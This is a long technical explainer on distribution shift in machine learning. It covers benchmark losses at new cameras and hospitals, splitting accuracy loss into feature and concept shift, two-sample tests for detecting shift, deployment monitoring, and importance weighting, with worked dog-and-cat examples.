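Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras in the wild and use a model to sort the photographs into 182 classes, one of which is "empty". The familiar photographs in the table came from the training cameras, but were taken on different days from the training photographs. At new cameras, accuracy fell by only 4 points, but macro F1 fell by 16. F1 combines how many of a species' photographs the model identifies with how often its predictions of that species are correct. Macro F1 averages this over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. About a third of the photographs are empty and a few species make up most of the rest, so accuracy can stay high while the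 model gets much worse at identifying the rare animals that conservationists most need to count.

This probably explains an apparent conflict with later work. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports no loss of accuracy at new cameras and suggests that training on so many sites may have helped, but overall accuracy can stay the same even when accuracy on rare species falls.

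The cameras differ in how often they record each class, as well as in background. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) found that half of them had recorded fewer than five of the 182 classes. A network can therefore learn to predict "impala" from a particular clearing. The paper also found that results at some new cameras were a poor guide to results at others. It compared two versions of a model saved during the same training runs. One scored 66.6% to the other's 64.1% on one set of new cameras, but 68.6% to 69.0% on another.

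The tissue slides come from five Dutch hospitals, ten from each. Koh and colleagues cut them into small images, and the model had to judge whether the centre of each image contained tumour. They used equal numbers of images with and without tumour from every hospital, so a change in how common tumours were cannot explain the loss. The slides differed between hospitals mainly in the stains that laboratories used to colour the tissue.

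The 23-point drop overstates the loss to expect at a typical new hospital. The familiar test images came from the same 30 slides as the training images, which inflates the 93.2%, and the researchers chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most unusual. The model scored 84.9% at a fourth hospital, although the researchers also used that hospital to decide when to stop training. Results at the test hospital varied a lot between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Later methods do better, and the generative classifier described earlier reached 90.8% on this benchmark.

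### A lower score does not always mean a loss from shift

A model may score worse in a new place because the task is harder there. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed wheat heads are difficult for any model to count. If a detector trained in Europe scores worse in North America, one trained in North America might score just as badly there.

Koh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. When they mixed images from the new regions into the wheat detector's training set, it scored 63.3% on those regions, compared with 49.6% without those images. For the tissue slides, they moved one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the test images were not too hard to classify.

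The same check can show that shift is not the cause. Koh and colleagues trained a model on records of New York police stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. They set it to find 60% of the weapons. In Manhattan, 22.4% of the people it flagged had a weapon, but in the Bronx only 7.5% did. Training on the same number of stops from the Bronx alone gave 7.4% in the Bronx, so more Bronx data would not have helped. The researchers suspect that the records for some places and groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

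Conversely, a shift can leave a model less accurate than one trained on newer data even when its score doesn't fall. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 predicted star ratings for reviews from 2014 to 2018 with 76.0% accuracy, slightly above its accuracy on its training reviews. Models trained on the later years did better, but by no more than 1.1 percentage points in any year.

In the driving dataset, the task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, appeared in each image. The inputs changed between New York and California, yet accuracy fell by only one point, and it rose on images taken outside daytime. Feature shift does little harm when the model handles the newly common inputs about as well as the old ones. The loss also depends on the task. A model can detect a car at night from its tail lights, but drawing an accurate box around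 the car is harder, and other researchers found losses at night on tasks of that kind.

Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops in accuracy, so their averages can't be used to estimate the loss in a typical deployment. Their results do show that large losses occur in ordinary applications. A visible change in the inputs is weak evidence of a large loss, as the datasets they left out show.

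### Hospital records

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites the software company Epic's warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals use the system, and outside researchers found that it performed substantially worse in practice than Epic had claimed. That comparison alone doesn't establish the cause. The patients may have been different, the same readings may have meant something different, or Epic's figure may have been too high from the start.

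Hospital records make these possibilities hard to separate because staff decide what goes into them. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, studied this problem in intensive-care patients. Their models predicted later death from laboratory tests taken in a patient's first 24 hours. They trained the models on people admitted on weekdays and evaluated them on people admitted at weekends, when the pattern of laboratory testing differs.

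If staff order a blood test for nearly everybody on weekdays but at weekends only for patients who worry them, more weekend records will lack the test, which is a change in P(x). Weekend records that include the test will also more often belong to very sick patients, which is a change in P(y|x). Jeanselme and colleagues found that ignoring the pattern of testing made predictions worse after the shift. Their model, which also learned to predict when the next tests would happen and which of 21 tests staff would order, was more robust. The study compares two groups within one database, so its shift is milder than a move to a new hospital, where equipment and treatment change too.

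### Splitting a loss into its parts

Cai and colleagues devised a way to estimate how much of a loss comes from changes in P(x) and how much from changes in P(y|x). Isolating a change in P(y|x) requires comparing the model's errors on the same inputs under the old labels and the new, which is possible only for inputs that occur in both training and deployment. At the collie club, for example, the training data had no labels for short-haired dogs, so there is no way to measure the model's errors on them under the old labels.

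The method therefore uses a third distribution, the shared distribution, made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in training and deployment, its shared density is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The shared mix gives little weight to inputs that are rare in either training or deployment. The accuracy loss splits into three steps. The first changes the inputs from the training mix to the shared mix and keeps the training labels. The second keeps the shared mix and changes to the deployment labels. The third keeps the deployment labels and changes the inputs from the shared mix to the deployment mix. The first and third steps measure feature shift, and the second measures concept shift.

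In an example with invented numbers, the shelter from the first section uses the dog program to send each animal to the dog wing or the cat wing. Its animals have the deployment mix from the original example. The shelter decides to house one cat in ten with the dogs because those cats grew up with dogs, which the photographs don't show. The program still sends 98% of these cats to the cat wing, so its error rate on all cats rises from 2% to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.6%.

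| Kind of animal | Training share | Deployment share | Shared share | Error, training labels | Error, deployment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired dogs | 47.5% | 5% | 14.2% | 2% | 2% |
| Short-haired dogs | 2.5% | 45% | 7.4% | 60% | 60% |
| Long-haired cats | 5% | 5% | 7.8% | 2% | 11.6% |
| Short-haired cats | 45% | 45% | 70.6% | 2% | 11.6% |

Multiplying shares by error rates gives the number of mistakes per thousand animals at each stage:

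| Inputs | Labels | Mistakes per thousand | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix | Training | 35 | |
| Shared mix | Training | 63 | 28, from P(x) |
| Shared mix | Deployment | 138 | 75, from P(y\|x) |
| Deployment mix | Deployment | 329 | 191, from P(x) |

Feature shift accounts for 219 of the 294 extra mistakes, or about three-quarters. Without the new housing rule, the stages would be 35, 63, 63 and 281, and the part due to a change in P(y|x) would be zero, as it should be for pure feature shift.

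The method attributes 75 mistakes to the new rule, but cancelling the rule would prevent only 48 (329 minus 281). The numbers differ because the second step measures the effect of changed labels on the shared mix, which is 78% cats, while cats are only half of the animals the shelter receives. In other cases, the effect in deployment can be larger than the effect on the shared mix. Cai and colleagues also warn that the division between the two feature-shift steps is somewhat arbitrary.

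With real photographs, nobody knows p(x) or q(x), so the method trains a second classifier to predict whether each input came from training or deployment. If the two samples are the same size, each training example is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment example by the estimated probability that it came from training. A short-haired dog from the training set would get a weight of 450/475, or 0.95, and one from deployment would get 0.05. The weighted average losses then estimate the two middle stages.

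For this, the developer needs only enough labelled deployment data to score a model, not to train one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that unlabelled data are not enough without a further assumption. The overnight swap of dog and cat labels was a case where unlabelled data would not be enough.

### Why the cause decides the remedy

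Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data from 2018, using models that predict whether a person has a job. In each case they knew the cause, because they had built the problem into the data:

| Training data | Main source of the loss | Remedy | Accuracy before → after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education; tested in Maryland | Change in P(y\|x) | Add education to the West Virginia data | 61% → 70% |
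| Only people aged 25 or under; tested on all ages | Inputs rare or absent in training | Collect data from people of all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under; tested on all ages | Change in P(x), with all ages present in training | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. Two people with the same inputs to the first model could therefore have different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding the education column fixed this without any training data from Maryland. Giving more weight to West Virginians who resembled Marylanders in age or sex would not have fixed it, because the model would still have lacked education data. If that data had been unavailable, the developer would have had to collect labels in Maryland.

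The two age problems are both feature shift, but they need different remedies. If the training set includes some older people, the developer can give them more weight in training. If it includes none, someone has to collect data on them. A developer who knows only that the inputs have shifted could therefore pay for an unnecessary survey or spend weeks on a reweighting algorithm that could not work.

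Cai and colleagues also applied the method to the features inside a satellite-image classifier trained with DANN, a technique that uses unlabelled deployment images to learn features that look alike in training and deployment. DANN reduced the loss due to a shift in those features, as intended. But the loss due to a change in the relation between features and labels grew, and the model did no better overall than one trained in the ordinary way. This is how feature shift becomes concept shift inside a model, since making two sets of features look alike does not ensure that a feature has the same relation to the labels in both places.

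### Tables of data often lack the column that matters

When a model loses accuracy on photographs, it is usually reasonable to suspect feature shift first, because people give a clear picture the same label wherever they see it. This is less safe to assume for tabular data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common kind. The paper argues that existing benchmarks concentrate on feature shift without saying so, and that conclusions about which methods work can fail to hold when P(y|x) changes.

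*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the likely reason, which is that tables often leave out variables that affect the answer, as the clinic did when it recorded dogs' weight but not their breed. A census row contains a few facts about a person, but that person's job prospects also depend on local employers, health and family. The study considers 7,650 pairs of places, far more than earlier work, using three datasets on income, moving house and public health insurance. However, all three datasets come from the same American census survey.

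The finding is good evidence that a developer working with social or economic tables should not assume pure feature shift, but it is weaker evidence about tables in general. The employment example shows that the answer can depend on a single column. Between the same two states, P(y|x) changes a lot when education is left out, and the problem is much smaller when it is included. A table of measurements from a factory machine might record nearly everything relevant. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* allows a broader test, with 15 tasks from areas including finance, education and healthcare.

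### When columns disappear

The education column was missing in both training and deployment. A column can also be present in training and disappear later, as when a sensor fails. This is the "feature shift" that Cheng and colleagues test in TabFSBench. They trained models on twelve datasets with every column present, then removed columns from the test data. They replaced each missing number with the column's training average and each missing category with the most common one.

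The table gives the average loss on tasks with two possible answers, as a share of the model's original accuracy. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, counts as a 25% loss.

| Model | 20% of columns removed | 40% removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 6.5% | 19.2% | 31.0% | 35.3% |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 3.5% | 10.5% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
| Plain neural network | 2.4% | 6.2% | 18.5% | 27.1% |
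| NODE (neural network) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3 8B (general language model) | 4.5% | 11.8% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| TabLLM (language model adapted to tables) | 2.2% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 8.0% |

Models built from decision trees, a common first choice for tabular data, lost more accuracy than most neural networks when columns were missing. Their losses were largest when predicting a number. LightGBM's typical error rose by 24% with a fifth of the columns missing and by 116% with four-fifths missing.

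A model can lose little accuracy because it had little to lose. NODE's loss was small, but it ranked 22nd of 24 models with every column present and 23rd with a fifth of them missing. CatBoost lost more but ranked second with complete data and first with a fifth of the columns missing. Models that did well with complete data generally did well with incomplete data, though ModernNCA fell from first to 22nd when a fifth of the columns were missing.

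TabLLM's last figure, a loss of only 8%, is hard to explain. When every column holds the same filler in every row, a model cannot tell the rows apart and can do no better than always giving the more common answer. A loss that small would mean that TabLLM barely beat that strategy on complete data, yet it ranked ninth there.

Which columns disappear matters as much as how many. Cheng and colleagues measured how strongly each column correlated with the answer and added up these correlations for the columns they removed. Larger totals tended to come with larger losses (correlation 0.74). Removing a column with little relevance sometimes improved the score.

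Losing a column differs from a shift in its values because it destroys information. Suppose a model predicts demand for heating from temperature and wind speed. In an unusually cold winter the thermometer gives unfamiliar but correct readings, which a better model could use. If the thermometer breaks and the software fills in 12 degrees every day, a frosty day and a mild one with the same wind become the same input. The filled-in rows have an unusual P(x), and their P(y|x) has also changed, because the recorded temperature no longer depends on the weather.

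Part of the loss is still avoidable. Cheng and colleagues also trained models on data with the same columns missing, and these did better than models trained with the columns and then tested without them. A developer who expects a sensor to fail can therefore keep a second model ready that never uses it, though this model will do worse than the original did when the sensor worked.

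## Detecting feature shift before labels arrive

Splitting a loss into its causes requires labels from deployment, which often arrive late. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a patient had the disease. The developer of the dog-versus-cat program has thousands of new photographs on the first day, but no record of which ones show dogs. The developer can immediately compare the new photographs with the training photographs. This can show whether P(x) has changed, but it is harder to tell from the comparison whether the change does any harm.

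Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test. The test reduces the difference between the samples to one number, the test statistic. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, and the p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. The developer picks a significance level, usually 5%, and treats any p-value below it as an alarm. At that level, the test raises a false alarm up to 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when the distribution has changed.

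### One feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a single numerical feature. For each possible value, it finds the share of each sample at or below that value, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose the developer measures the animals' coats in ten training photographs and ten new ones:

| Coat no longer than | Training photographs | New photographs | Gap |
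|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 4 cm | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| 6 cm | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| 8 cm | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

If no other length gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.4. With ten photographs in each sample, chance produces a gap that large about 42% of the time, so the test raises no alarm. With forty in each sample, the same gap has a p-value of about 0.003.

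Testing more features makes a false alarm more likely. If the developer tests 32 independent features at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of features, so an alarm requires a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less however the features are related, but it reduces the power to detect real shifts. The coat-length result, with a p-value of 0.003, would no longer be significant.

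Tests that take one feature at a time cannot detect a change that is only in how features vary together, whatever correction is applied and however much data is collected. For example, two thermometers in one room might always agree, each reading 10 degrees half of the time and 20 degrees the other half. Then one breaks and starts replaying old readings at random. Each thermometer still reads 10 degrees half of the time, so neither feature has changed on its own, but the two now disagree half of the time.

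### All the features at once

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole inputs. It uses a kernel, k(a, b), which here is a score for how similar two inputs are:

MMD² = average k within training + average k within deployment − 2 × average k between the two

If the two distributions are the same, a training photograph is on average as similar to a new photograph as to another training photograph, and the terms cancel. A crude kernel would score two animals as 1 if they are of the same kind (long-haired dog, short-haired dog, and so on) and 0 otherwise. In the original example, two random training animals match with probability 0.431, two deployment animals with probability 0.410, and a training animal and a deployment animal with probability 0.240. MMD² is then 0.431 + 0.410 − 2 × 0.240 = 0.361.

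A more common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which falls smoothly as inputs get further apart. It is a characteristic kernel, meaning it can distinguish any two distributions, as *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains. With enough readings, it would detect the broken thermometer.

To judge whether 0.361 is large, the developer runs a permutation test. For each shuffle, the developer pools the two samples, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². If the null hypothesis is true, the real split is like any other random split. To get the p-value, the developer counts the shuffles whose MMD² is at least as large as the real value, adds one, and divides by the number of shuffles plus one. If 3 of 199 shuffles meet that condition, the p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. As *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action*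 (2026) notes, the test controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size.

The third approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) set out the steps in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. An engineer mixes equal numbers of old photographs, labeled 0, and new ones, labeled 1, then trains a classifier on one part of the mixture and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the old and new distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess, so its number of right answers is distributed like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The probability of getting 60 or more right out of 100 is then about 3%.

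In the dog example, the best possible classifier would answer "old" for long-haired dogs and "new" for short-haired dogs, guess for cats, and be right 71% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, testing it on 50 photographs would give a power of about 93%. If the best possible accuracy were only 52%, reaching a power of 90% would take about 5,300 photographs. The classifier also needs separate photographs for training, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives this splitting of the data as a reason the method does not suit small samples. The method's advantage is that the classifier also ranks the photographs by how likely they are to be new, so the developer could look at the top of the list and see short-haired dogs.

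### How many examples the tests need

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared all three approaches on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). They altered the test data by adding noise to images, rotating, moving and enlarging them, removing examples of one class, or making small changes calculated to fool a classifier, and sometimes combined two of these. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and each test used between 10 and 10,000 images.

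An image has too many pixels for most tests to work well, so the researchers also tried reducing each image to a short list of numbers first. One such list was the set of class probabilities that an ordinary image classifier gave for it. The table shows how often some of the combinations detected a shift at the 5% level:

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
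| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on the output of an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier telling old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on class probabilities did best on average, even with the Bonferroni correction. It is convenient because anyone who runs a classifier already has these probabilities. But with 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts and only 14% of small ones. The researchers did not run MMD on 10,000 images because it compares every pair, so its computing time grows with the square of the sample size.

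The ranking does not hold for every dataset. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, ran several of these tests on samples of 50 from real shifts. The test on class probabilities detected the shift 87% of the time on tissue slides from a new hospital but 46% of the time on heart-disease records from different countries. The classifier test detected these shifts 59% and 98% of the time, respectively. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that methods that score how unusual each input is, which did poorly on unseen breeds, also have difficulty detecting small shifts.

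Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced three of the *Failing Loudly* methods with average differences of 3 to 5 percentage points. They then tried five tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop, where they had changed an artificial label column in known places. The column-by-column Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on every block of rows, changed or not. The table contained identifier columns, and the researchers had taken the first rows of each block instead of a random sample, so the identifiers always differed from those in the reference data. When the changes were large, a fast approximation of MMD, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of rows, detected 80% of the affected blocks and raised false alarms on 3% of the others. It was unreliable when fewer than 0.6% of the labels had changed.

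### Finding the features that moved

An engineer with 25 sensors needs to know which one to repair. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) tests whether each feature's distribution, given all the others, has changed. For two thermometers that normally agree, the test checks whether one still reads 20 degrees whenever the other does. If the relationship between two features breaks, predictions of both are affected, so the method selects the feature with the largest change.

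To detect feature shift quickly, researchers can fit one probability density to the old data and another to the new, then compare the slopes of the densities' logarithms along each feature. One calculation gives the result for all the features.

Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 related sensors and shuffled the readings of one, which left its distribution unchanged but broke its links to the others. When those links had been strongest, their method detected the fault and identified the right sensor 96% of the time, while testing each sensor separately almost never did. Their method's success rate fell to 13% when the links had been weakest, because the other sensors' readings then carried little information about the shuffled one.

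*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* builds on the classifier test. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to tell old rows from new ones, removes the columns the forest relied on most, and repeats until the forest can no longer tell them apart. This also detects changed relationships between columns, but it is slow on large tables. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one neural network on 1,350 datasets with simulated faults, so that it can process a new table without further training. The network was about as accurate as the random-forest method and 36 times faster on average. On one medical table, it took 2 minutes instead of up to 13 hours. However, it did worse on some very slight distortions. Both methods assume that some of the columns have not shifted.

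### Harmless alarms and harmful shifts

With enough data, a two-sample test detects even tiny differences, and real data always differ a little. A developer who compares enough photographs will therefore get an alarm every month. For two samples of n inputs each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at the 5% level when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds roughly 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is 19 percentage points for samples of 100, 1.9 for samples of 10,000 and 0.19 for samples of a million.

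Rabanser and colleagues found two cases in which tests detected a shift that did not harm the classifier. In one, the training images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. In the other, they tested the standard split of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers had treated as random for decades. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open. The p-value for this difference was about 3 in 10 billion.

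A harmful shift can also be small. Suppose short-haired dogs rise from 25 in a thousand photographs to 50, and long-haired dogs fall by the same number. With the error rates from the original example, the program's mistakes rise from 35 to 49 in a thousand, an increase of 40%. The share of short-haired animals rises by only 2.5 percentage points, which does not reach the alarm threshold until each sample has about 6,000 photographs.

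The size of a change also doesn't show how harmful it is. The program answers "dog" for 49% of the training photographs but only 24% of the deployment photographs, because it mistakes so many short-haired dogs for cats. In another town, where dogs have the same coats as in training but make up only 24% of the animals, the program also answers "dog" about 24% of the time. Its error rate there is 2.7%, compared with 28% in the first town, but a test that uses only the program's answers cannot detect this difference.

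Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling a few well-chosen examples. The developer trains the classifier that tells old photographs from new, has someone label the photographs it is most certain are new, and checks the program's answers on them. In their experiments, this meant labeling only between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 of the images. The chosen photographs are the least typical ones, so the result can warn of a problem but can't be used to estimate the program's overall accuracy. In the dog example, nearly all of them would show short-haired dogs, which the program gets wrong most often.

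Feature shift is harder to detect in data that drifts naturally over time. When Kulinski and colleagues kept real sensor records in their original order, their test raised an alarm every time because of this drift, whether or not they had tampered with a sensor. When they set the threshold using stretches of ordered data to allow for the drift, the test detected 9% of the tampering in household energy records, compared with 96% when they shuffled the records in time. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) found the same trade-off in detectors that use labels. Thresholds set on shuffled data gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on real ordered streams, and thresholds set on ordered streams left almost no power to detect shift.

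### Training models to disagree

Ginsberg and colleagues define a harmful shift as one after which the developer can no longer assume that the model generalises. Their method, Detectron, needs no new labels. It trains further models to give the right answers on the training data while disagreeing with the original model on the new inputs. A model cannot easily do both if the training data determine the answers for the new inputs. It can do both at the collie club, because the training photographs don't determine the answer for short-haired dogs. Detectron in effect uses this underspecification to test for shift.

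For each new input, the disagreement loss is the average of −log(probability) over every class except the one the original model chose. With two classes, this means training on the class the original model did not choose. The method multiplies this loss by 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new inputs. With 50 new photographs the weight is 1/51, so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than classifying one more training photograph correctly.

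Detectron trains up to five such models in turn, each on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with the original. The statistic is the share of new inputs on which at least one of them disagrees. Even on familiar inputs this share is above zero, so the developer first repeats the procedure about 100 times with held-out inputs from the training source. The test raises an alarm if the share for the new inputs exceeds 95% of these results. A second version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the models' average probabilities are spread over the classes. The table shows how often that version detected three real shifts, compared with the best of seven older methods in each case:

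| Shift | Best older method, 10 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Best older method, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version of it | 33% | 35% | 74% | 92% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 42% | 97% | 89% | 100% |
| Heart-disease records from different countries | 15% | 45% | 98% | 100% |

Detecting a new hospital from ten images is impressive, and the practical advantage is larger than the table shows, because a developer would not know in advance which older method was best. But all three shifts reduced accuracy, and the researchers measured false alarms only where nothing had changed, so the experiment does not show that Detectron ignores harmless shifts. When models that fit the training data easily disagree about an input, those data leave the answer open, but the original model may still be right. Detectron can also miss a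 harmful shift. If every model in the family that fits the training data mistakes pointers for cats, none of them will disagree and there will be no alarm.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested harmless shifts. They worked with prior-fitted networks, large pretrained models that take a whole labelled table as part of their input and make predictions without further training. Retraining such a network is impractical, so their method, CALD, briefly adjusts only its last part. The adjustment rewards right answers on a small labelled set from the training source and disagreement on the new rows. These two aims conflict less when the new rows have shifted than when they are familiar, which lets the loss on the labelled set fall further. CALD therefore flags a shift when that loss is unusually low.

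On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and was much less likely to raise alarms on harmless ones. The theory behind it is less complete, because the proof that the loss falls covers only extreme shifts and requires a condition that failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. They also measured the conflict between the two aims directly and found that it weakened under shift on nine of the ten.

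### Monitoring day after day

A developer who runs a 5% test every day for a month has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, if the days are independent. Sequential methods limit the chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from 2022 by Podkopaev and Ramdas that does this with a steady supply of labels. The method tracks the model's average error since launch and calculates a lower bound on it that, with high probability, holds on every day at once. It raises an alarm when that lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a tolerance the developer chooses. This avoids alarms about shifts that do not increase the error.

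Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of labels this takes. A second model labels the plentiful unlabelled inputs, and a few true labels correct its mistakes. In its basic form, the estimate is

error = error on unlabelled inputs by machine labels + (true error − error by machine labels, both on the labelled inputs)

Suppose the dog program's answers differ from the machine labels on 20% of 1,000 unlabelled photographs. On another 50 photographs, which a person has labelled, the program's error rate is 28% measured against the true labels and 18% measured against the machine labels. The estimate of its overall error rate is then 20 + (28 − 18) = 30%. This estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are poor, so the limit on false alarms holds without any assumption about their quality. The person has to label a random selection, because labelling only the doubtful photographs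 would bias the correction.

Both methods track the average error since launch, so they react slowly to a late change. If the program has an error rate of 3.5% for 90 days and 28.1% from then on, its average error takes another 23 days to rise by five percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, even a monitor given the exact error rate every day would not raise an alarm until then.

Other monitors need no labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that replaces the true errors with the output of a model trained to predict them. Zhang and colleagues object that the method's limit on false alarms depends on calibration assumptions that are hard to check. Networks are overconfident on unseen breeds, which is a good reason to take this objection seriously.

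*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor on 800 combinations of classifier and shift. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800, but 106 of these did not count as valid detections because it had also raised a false alarm, either before the shift began or on a matching stream with no shift.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

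No label-free test can detect concept shift that leaves P(x) unchanged, such as the animal shelter's decision to house its smallest dogs with the cats. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm 5% of the time whether or not the shelter has changed its rule, and more photographs will not help. Adding the program's answers to the data does not help either, because the program calculates them from the photographs.

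MMD can detect a change in P(y|x) alone if the true class is one of the columns it compares. Pullu and colleagues ran it this way on artificial data streams in which P(y|x) changed and P(x) did not, and it detected the change in all five families of streams. In deployment, as they note, that column would hold the model's own output, and an unchanged model's output would give no sign of the change.

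The same limit applies after an alarm, which is evidence that P(x) has changed but does not show whether P(y|x) has changed too. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that developers usually cannot verify that P(y|x) is unchanged without testing it explicitly, which requires labels. Labeling a small random sample can reveal a large change but may miss one confined to a small part of the inputs.

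## Reweighting the training data to match deployment

A developer who has detected a shift in the inputs can sometimes repair the model without collecting new labels, using a method statisticians call importance weighting. The training set for the dog-versus-cat program has 25 short-haired dogs in a thousand photographs, while deployment has 450 in every thousand. The developer can count each of those 25 photographs 18 times during training. Each photograph of a long-haired dog gets a weight of 50/475, or about a tenth, and each photograph of a cat still counts once.

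### The weighting identity

Let p(x) be the density of training inputs at x, and q(x) the density of deployment inputs. The importance weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). If ℓ(x) is again the model's expected loss on input x, then

deployment risk = sum over x of q(x) · ℓ(x) = sum over x of p(x) · w(x) · ℓ(x)

The last expression is an average over training inputs, with each loss multiplied by its weight. The developer can therefore use labelled training examples to estimate any model's deployment risk, or train a new model by minimising the weighted average. With the program's original error rates (60% on short-haired dogs and 2% on everything else), the weighted training photographs give 1 + 270 + 1 + 9 = 281 mistakes in a thousand, the same as in deployment.

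The identity needs two conditions. First, P(y|x) must be the same in training and deployment, since otherwise ℓ(x) would differ between the two. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) starts from the weight for a general shift, q(x, y)/p(x, y), and shows that P(y|x) cancels when it has not changed. The remaining weight, q(x)/p(x), depends only on the inputs, so the developer can estimate it without labels. Second, the training support must cover the deployment support. If some deployment inputs never occur in training, p(x) is zero there and the weight is undefined.

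In the braking example, 90% of the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and 90% of the deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2. The weights are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 in the lower range and 0.9/0.1 = 9 in the upper range. The weighted mean of x is 0.9 × 1/9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 9 × 1.5 = 1.4, the same as the mean in deployment, and the other averages in the formula for the line also take their deployment values. With ample data, the weighted fit is therefore 2.38x − 1.21, and the deployment error falls from 0.26 to 0.063. That is the best any straight line can do. (A model with an x² term would be right without weights.)

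### What weighting costs

Weighting makes the estimates noisier, because a few examples now determine most of the result. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) use in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, converts the weights into an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is n, the number of examples. In the braking example, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.9 × 1/81 + 0.1 × 81 = 8.1, so the effective sample size is n/8.1. A thousand training examples count as about 123. Most of the information comes from the 100 or so examples in the upper range, which carry 90% of the total weight. A thousand of the dog photographs count as about 116.

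### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for photographs, so the developer has to estimate the weights from the training inputs and a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other works badly when there are many features. Where p(x) is close to zero, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the ratio.

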